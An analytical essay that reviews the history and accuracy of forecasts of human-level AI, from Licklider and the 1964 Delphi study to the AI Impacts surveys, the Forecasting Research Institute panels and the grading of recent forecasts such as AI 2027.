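In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider cited an early forecast by a multidisciplinary group that had examined the Air Force's future research problems. The group estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance". Licklider did not name the members or say how they arrived at the date.

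Licklider used the estimate to argue for his own programme. If developing close cooperation between people and computers took five years, there would be 15 years left to use it before machines could manage alone. He then added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", so the partnership could end anywhere between 1975 and 2465. This is as vague as McCarthy's later range of five to 500 years, but it weakened Licklider's case less, because the cooperation was worth developing even if it lasted only ten years.

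The group named 1980 as the earliest date, so a longer wait does not strictly refute its prediction, but 1980 was too early as a guess at the actual date. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, American forces used an AI program called DART to plan the transport of troops and cargo. Human planners ran the program and revised its plans, which is the kind of partnership Licklider had in mind.

### The Delphi study of 1964

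RAND researchers developed the Delphi technique because a committee's most senior or persuasive member could sway its estimate. The technique questions experts separately and shows them the group's answers without names. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used it to ask experts about the next 50 years. They approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects including automation, space and war, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

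The science panel shows how the rounds worked:

1. The panel members proposed inventions that were needed and feasible within 50 years, which gave a list of 49.
2. Each member estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in various periods. From these answers the researchers worked out the year by which that person gave it a 50 per cent chance.
3. The researchers reported where the panel agreed, reworded some unclear items and asked members with very different dates for their reasons.
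4. They circulated the minority's reasons and asked for dates again.

The panel's answers could change greatly between rounds. Its first median date for the widespread use of drugs to alter personality was 2050, which moved to 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last.

In an early version of the question on machine intelligence, Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They replaced this with a question about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to between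 1984 and 2000.

Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of clearer wording producing agreement. But the first change also made the target much easier, since a machine could do very well on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth. The panel members had also seen how their colleagues answered. The study can't separate these effects, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that the feedback put mild social pressure on the panel.

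No machine met the condition by 1990 or 2000. In March 2023, 33 years after the panel's median date, the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five verbal parts of a standard adult intelligence test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. Those parts did not test it on diagrams, and it is doubtful that a score designed to rank people means the same thing for a program trained on a lot of text about such tests. If his result counts as meeting the condition, the panel's third-round range included the right year, but the narrower range from its final round did not.

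The panels did allow for delay. For events they expected by 2000, the wait until they were 90 per cent confident was typically about 1.8 times the wait until they were 50 per cent confident. If the IQ machine followed this pattern, the 26 years from 1964 to 1990 imply 90 per cent confidence by

1964 + 1.8 × 26 ≈ 2011.

That would still have been too early. The panels underestimated population growth, however. Bauman points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (RAND, 2020) that they expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion.

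The panels were also small. On average, a panel returned 14.5 questionnaires per round, so a quarter of a panel was only three or four people.

### The poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field and reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He asked how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". He presented the answers only as samples of opinion, because he thought there was no objective basis for a forecast.

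Muehlhauser gives the results from another 1973 paper, by Oscar Firschein and colleagues:

| Answer | Share | Period | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Not refuted |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. No whole number out of 67 rounds to 32 per cent, so a few people probably skipped the question.

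Nearly three-quarters of those who answered thought it would take more than 20 years, well beyond the "15 years" that *Life* had attributed to unnamed researchers in 1970. The poll included people who worked close to the field but not in it, and some opinions may have changed since then. Still, the poll suggests that the best-known forecasts were more optimistic than most of the profession.

The first group was plainly wrong by the end of 1992. The second group's deadline passed at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT made elementary mistakes in reasoning and could not learn a job as an adult does, so it did not meet the condition, though this is open to argument. About three-fifths of the answers had therefore failed. If the second group's answers were spread evenly over their 30 years, the median answer was about 2014, which was also wrong.

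The most cautious group may have succeeded partly because of the wording. "More than 50 years" has no end date, so it covers both someone who expected such a machine in 2025 and someone who thought nobody would ever build one.

Michie did not define "adult human level" in the article either. He argued there that a trip to the tobacconist's is much harder for a machine than a flight to the Moon and back, because the stairs may be blocked, the door locked or the weather wet, and nobody can prepare for every combination. If the poll's standard includes such errands, a program that only answers questions cannot meet it.

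### What the missing probabilities conceal

The respondents apparently did not say how confident they were. Suppose one of them gave a 40 per cent chance to the first 20 years, 35 per cent to the next 30 and 25 per cent to any later time or never. The first period is the most likely, so this person might have ticked "20 years or less". But the cumulative chance does not reach 50 per cent until the second period, so "20 to 50 years" would also have been a reasonable answer.

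The table also doesn't show how badly the first group did, because it lists the same wrong answer for someone who was 40 per cent sure of success by 1992 and someone who was 95 per cent sure. In this respect the poll was less informative than the 1964 study, which had asked for dates at both 50 and 90 per cent confidence.

Michie's poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming". These words are also vague, since "substantial" could mean 5 per cent to one person and 50 per cent to another.

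### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the subject conducted before 2005. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including people at two conferences and authors of highly cited work on AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31 per cent) replied. The survey asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040.

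The research project AI Impacts then began a series of larger surveys, led by Katja Grace. The first, in 2016, went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The project repeated it in 2022 and expanded it to six publication venues in 2023. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without serious disruption.

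Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Others gave the chance within set numbers of years, a format that tends to produce later dates. The researchers fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The survey's main date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50 per cent, which can differ from the median of the respondents' individual 50 per cent dates.

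A combined forecast can look moderate even when the respondents strongly disagree. If one respondent sees a 90 per cent chance that such machines will arrive within 30 years and another sees a 10 per cent chance, their average is 50 per cent.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | About 15 per panel | IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 26 |
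| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Adult human level | About 2014 (estimated from the groups) | 42 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 170 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |

### Tasks and whole occupations

AI Impacts asked other respondents when every human occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be close to the date for tasks, and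 no later.

The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so this result doesn't require any individual to have been inconsistent. The two groups should also have had similar opinions on average, so the questions themselves must account for most of the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, points out some differences besides the definitions. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had to consider several particular jobs, and they weren't told to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

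Respondents may have thought of difficulties when picturing a surgeon or a lorry driver that they didn't think of when asked about "every task". Or, despite the instructions, they may not have separated what machines could do from what hospitals and customers would accept. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or which date is closer to what the researchers believe, so anyone who quotes 2047 as their forecast should also mention 2116.

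### Who answers

The response rate in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in 2022 and about 15 per cent in 2023. A low rate can bias the results if researchers' willingness to reply depends on their forecasts. Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 researchers, half of whom expect human-level machines within 25 years. If 20 per cent of that half reply but only 10 per cent of the others do, the survey gets 1,000 replies from the first group and 500 from the second. The response rate is 15 per cent, and two-thirds of the respondents expect human-level machines within 25 years, although only half of the researchers surveyed do.

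This bias could go in either direction, since a researcher who thinks the subject is hype may be eager to say so. A larger sample doesn't remove it. The 2023 survey had 2,778 replies, enough to keep chance variation small, but we don't know what the 85 per cent who didn't reply would have said.

### Why the dates move

Much of the variation among the surveys comes from asking different people about different events. A person's predicted date can also move without any mistake or change of mind. Someone who always thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of success in the coming year will expect a 50 per cent chance of success within about 34 years, because 0.98<sup>34</sup> is about 0.5. After ten years without success, their date for a 50 per cent chance will be ten years later.

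In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the predicted date for machines to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank by seven years. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys and are the obvious explanation, since they could do many things that researchers had expected to take longer. However, the date for full automation of occupations moved even more, from 2164 to 2116, and forecasts that change by decades in a year were probably not very firm. The 2023 survey also drew on more publication venues, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change.

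### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks the same panel questions about AI, which makes it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change of respondents. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported answers from April and May. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

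The "if" makes an important difference. Someone who held both of the experts' median answers would give AGI by 2050 an overall probability of

0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent.

For this person, the chance would not reach 50% until after 2050. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which the AI Impacts question includes. On most readings this makes the panel's target easier to reach, yet its experts gave a later date than the researchers surveyed in 2023, even though AI had improved a great deal since then. The choice of experts and the form of the question seem to affect forecasts at least as much as three years of progress.

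### The spread in 1972 and 2026

In 1972, 27 per cent of respondents chose 20 years or less and 42 per cent chose more than 50. In 2026, the median expert's answers implied a 40 per cent chance of AGI within 24 years and a 20 per cent chance that it would not arrive before 2100. At first sight, opinion has moved towards earlier arrival but remains almost as widely spread.

But the two sets of percentages measure different things. The 1972 figures are shares of respondents, so they show how much people disagreed but not how certain each person was. The 2026 figures show how uncertain a typical expert is. They would be the same if the whole panel agreed exactly, so they can't show whether experts disagree more or less than they did in 1972.

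Researchers still disagreed widely in 2016. In that year's AI Impacts survey, respondents from Asia gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task within 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The two groups worked in the same field and published at the same conferences, but their forecasts differed by 44 years, longer than the wait implied by the median answer in 1972.

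## What the forecasts have in common and how they have been scored

Later writers mostly quote the same few forecasts. The table lists the main ones made by named people, with the time between each forecast and its predicted date.

| Forecaster | Year | Target | Date given | Years ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Average interrogator wrong 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | 50 | Met about 2025 |
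| Turing | 1952 | Machine with a chance under unlimited questioning | 2052 or later | At least 100 | Probably too cautious |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | 10 | Met in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 | 10 | Met in 1996 or 2025, or still unmet |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Music of aesthetic value | 1967 | 10 | Arguably met in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Psychological theories as programs | 1967 | 10 | Not met |
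| Good | 1958 | Really useful artificial brain | 1978 (1972 to 1988) | 20 | Missed on most readings |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | 1980 | 20 | Not met |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | 16 | Missed |
| McCarthy, as Moravec recalled | 1963 | Fully intelligent machine | 1973 | 10 | Missed |
| Shannon | 1963 | Nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks | 1973 to 1983 | 10 to 20 | Correct |
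| Samuel | 1964 | Businessmen discussing tasks with computers | About 1984 | 20 | Met about 2022 |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Up to 35 | Not met |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1992 to 1997 | A generation | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 | Not met |
| Minsky, according to *Life* (he denied it) | 1970 | Intelligence of an average human being | 1973 to 1978 | 3 to 8 | Missed |
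| McCarthy | 1977 | Intelligent machine | 1982 to 2477 | 5 to 500 | Open |

Four of these forecasts came true late, fairly clearly or at least arguably. Turing allowed 50 years for his five-minute game, and it took about 75. Samuel allowed 20 years for conversation with office computers, and it took about 58. Simon and Newell allowed ten years each for chess and music, and both took about 40. The delays were all between 25 and 38 years, but the total waits ranged from one and a half to four times the forecast, so these cases give no simple rule for correcting a new date. They also leave out the forecasts of general intelligence, whose delays nobody can measure yet.

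McCarthy's range is still open. All the other forecasts were too early except Shannon's forecast and Turing's radio estimate. Both men predicted that something would take a long time.

Forecasts of broad ability commonly put it about 20 years away. Good's forecasts of 1958, 1962 and 1970 and Simon's of 1960 were all for 16 to 24 years ahead. But three of those four are Good's, so the pattern may be mainly one man's opinion. Larger collections of forecasts have the same problem.

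### Turning statements into dates

By 2018 there were about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, "of varying levels of quality", according to an AI Impacts count cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The best-known study, *How We're Predicting AI* by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), used a much smaller collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

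To compare the 95, Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
- If the statement summed up a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the forecast concerned a machine somewhat below or above human level and gave no other date, he used its date unchanged.

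Phrases such as "within thirty years" had to be interpreted, because they could mean a range or an end date. The rules work well enough for Good's predicted date of 1994, give or take ten years, but they would turn McCarthy's estimate of five to 500 years into the single year 2229, which he surely did not intend.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead records, for each statement, the earliest year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the latest year at which the speaker implied it was less likely than not. "About 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives 2080 as the latest year and no earliest year.

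AI Impacts also removed duplicates, large surveys and repeated forecasts by the same person less than ten years apart. After some additions and other deletions, 65 entries remained. Armstrong's method gives a median date of 2030 both before and after these changes, while AI Impacts' method gives 2037 as the median year for AI being more likely than not. This seven-year difference comes from reading the same kind of statement differently, and it is large for a collection used to measure forecasting errors.

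### Clustering and lifetimes

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 forecasts, or 36 per cent, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They discuss a common explanation, which is that forecasters who say twenty years can say their work will soon matter, but are unlikely to see the forecast fail during their careers. They called the clustering among experts weak evidence of a preference for such dates. That seems fair, since nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside the range.

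They also tested the idea that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, known as the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later checked whether older forecasters predicted shorter waits, as they would if people aimed for the end of their own lives, but the correlation between age and wait was −0.017, or practically zero.

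Armstrong and Sotala had expected such forecasts to be poor no matter who made them. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but someone forecasting the first human-level machine gets no such practice.

They also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that progresses steadily with money and effort, such as making faster chips, and managers can often predict how long it will take. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because they know they can't predict insight. Many forecasters have predicted that machine intelligence would arrive when computers matched some estimate of the brain's computing power, which assumes that the remaining work is grind.

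### The mistake about experts

The most quoted result of the 2012 study was that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014. The result is based on a mistake, as *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The public spreadsheet had a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. This label was given to 62 forecasts, the same as the number of "experts" in the study, and the remaining 33 matched the number of "non-experts".

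As a result, an AI researcher who explained his reasoning could count as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed article in *Life*, counted as an expert.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the kind of person who made them. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

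| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' forecasts differ by decades, but the samples since 2000 are tiny, with 13 forecasts from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the other groups.

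The differences between the groups don't show which one knows best. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out that people who think general intelligence is near are more likely to choose a career in it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. AGI researchers may instead be optimistic because they know something that others don't, and the figures would be the same in either case.

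### Whether AI is always twenty years away

The collection gives some support to the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Forecasts made before and after 2000 predict similar waits for it, and the correlation between a forecast's date and the length of the predicted wait is only 0.13.

But the median wait was 30 years, and most of the forecasts come from a single period of about twenty years, which is too short to establish an "always". The early forecasts also look different. All six from before 1980 gave waits below the median. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of all six falling below it would be

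(1/2)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6 per cent.

Hardly anyone gave a date between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts from those years in the collection, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, all based on projecting the growth of computer power. Muehlhauser thinks most researchers had learned from the failures of the peak years, 1956 to 1973. The field boomed again in the early 1980s, but this boom was mainly about selling expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. In 1984 senior researchers were already warning each other about an "AI winter" if expectations ran too high.

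Muehlhauser also grouped the forecasts by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These three groups made 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70 per cent. (He puts the remainder at 29, which must be a slip, since only 19 are left.) MIRI paid for the search and created the website that carried most of Kruel's interviews. A search by people with other contacts might have produced quite different dates.

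Even a perfect search would find only the predictions people chose to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why predictions that AI will arrive soon are published more often. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to want the book.

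The way people record forecasts can add to the bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection counted Kurzweil's side as a forecast but left out Kapor's, although betting that no computer will pass by then is also a prediction about timing.

These effects could produce the joke even if nobody postponed a date. Suppose that in every decade one researcher in five expects human-level AI within about twenty years, and only they write about it. A reader looking back would find the same forecast in every decade and conclude that the field keeps making the same mistake, even though four-fifths of researchers disagreed with the forecast each time and different people may have made it.

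AI Impacts estimates the size of publication bias by comparing published statements with surveys of similar people, whose decision to respond depended less on whether they expected AI soon. Survey respondents gave later dates, but the difference was less than a decade, which is too small to explain forecasts that were wrong by thirty years or more. The early optimists were too optimistic, though fewer people shared their view than the published record suggests.

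Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the 15 that had already failed, because those 15 predicted much the same range of waits for machine intelligence as the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this conclusion doesn't follow.

Short forecasts fail first, so if people's forecasting habits stay the same, the failed forecasts should be shorter on average than the whole collection. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed: three ten-year, two 20-year and one 30-year. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. A close match between the failures and the whole collection is therefore, if anything, a sign that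 habits have changed, although 15 failures are too few to show much.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Since 2022 many forecasts about AI have gone wrong in the opposite direction. In that year, 169 superforecasters and experts on various global threats took part in a forecasting tournament. By 2025 some of its questions about AI had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

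| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because a better language model tends to do better at all four. The forecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake about language models than four separate ones. If the results were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' figures would give a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' figures would give about one in 500.

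The tournament's forecasters were not cautious about technology in general, since they were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the tournament's first 38 answered questions, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

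A later panel made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecasts were 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

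The panel's forecast for 2030 was out of date within months, though this is less dramatic than it sounds. The set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's article pointed out, so each was worth nearly seven points. When the panel answered, four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The set also changes every few months, and a new one might be harder.

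People who expected fast progress did better. About the beginning of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about the year ahead. Most had found it through the organisation's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

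| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
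| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too cautious on two and too hopeful on one. Their revenue forecasts were too low by a factor of nearly two, even though they were probably among the most optimistic people available to survey. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated revenue figure for OpenAI. But even from a better starting figure of about $6.4 billion, revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple.

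These successes don't show that the respondents were right about 2030. Those who expected human-level machines by that date forecast the year's results no better than those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how well the tests measure a machine's ability to replace a worker.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI companies automating their own research, with many checkable predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored these in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the story.

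In the story, a machine surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. This estimate is rough because AI speeds up its own development in the story, so a slow start would delay later events by more than simple division suggests. The grading also stopped at the end of 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecasts.

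Their own dates have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By this he means an AI good enough that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier. A forecast that shifts by more than a year in three months responds quickly to evidence, but its exact date is too unstable to plan around.

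On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The date moved one or two years later in about a year and a half, so the expected wait stayed at a little over six years. To qualify, a system must score well on tests and also meet other requirements, such as controlling a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster can therefore be impressed by progress in mathematics and programming without changing the predicted date.

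Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI was plausible by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would become less important. One person did the grading, and the essay's date for AGI has not yet passed.

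The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts had no probabilities attached, so it is impossible to tell how good a rate of 48 per cent full hits is, which could be excellent for bold claims or poor for safe ones.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, judges that the leaders of AI companies have been too optimistic but also "among the most right about recent progress". It expects events to happen perhaps a few years later than they predict. This fits the record since 2022 fairly well, but not the record of the 1960s forecasters, who were also close to the work and were wrong by decades.

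### Whether machines have already got there

Some people now think the main forecast has come true. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind that works like ours. No human is good at everything, and we still consider people intelligent when they make things up or misremember. As evidence, Chen and colleagues cited GPT-4.5's success in the San Diego experiment and the gold-medal results in mathematics.

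This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a machine do everything. It is weaker as an argument that machines have general intelligence, because the San Diego games were mostly small talk and the Olympiad covers only one subject. A person who can't yet do a job can usually learn it over several months and retain it. A machine's ability to do the same is separate from how much it knew at the start.

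In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how close AI systems are to human-level general intelligence. They divided intelligence into ten broad abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed for testing people, and weighted them equally. A well-educated adult would score 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics and general knowledge but scored zero for long-term memory storage.

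GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer systems may well score higher. The total can also hide an important weakness. A machine with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90 per cent, yet it would have to relearn its job every day. Its memory score would be more useful than the total for judging whether it could replace an office worker.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 can support either side. With software that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score, which looks like the ability to learn something new. Anyone who counts that software as part of the machine can say that the machine passed, but it scored only 62.7 per cent with the standard software, so others can say that it still lacks something people have.

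Paid work is a harder test. In October 2025, researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best AI agent did only 2.5 per cent of them well enough for a client to accept, even though models could by then win gold medals in mathematics. Agents have improved a great deal in the year since.

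The older targets divide along the same lines. Machines have won Turing's five-minute game. They can't do "any work that a man can do", which Simon expected by 1980, and they don't far surpass people at every intellectual activity, which Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires. The main dispute is over targets in between, such as Michie's "adult human level".

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's judgment as the test in one question, asking forecasters whether he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.
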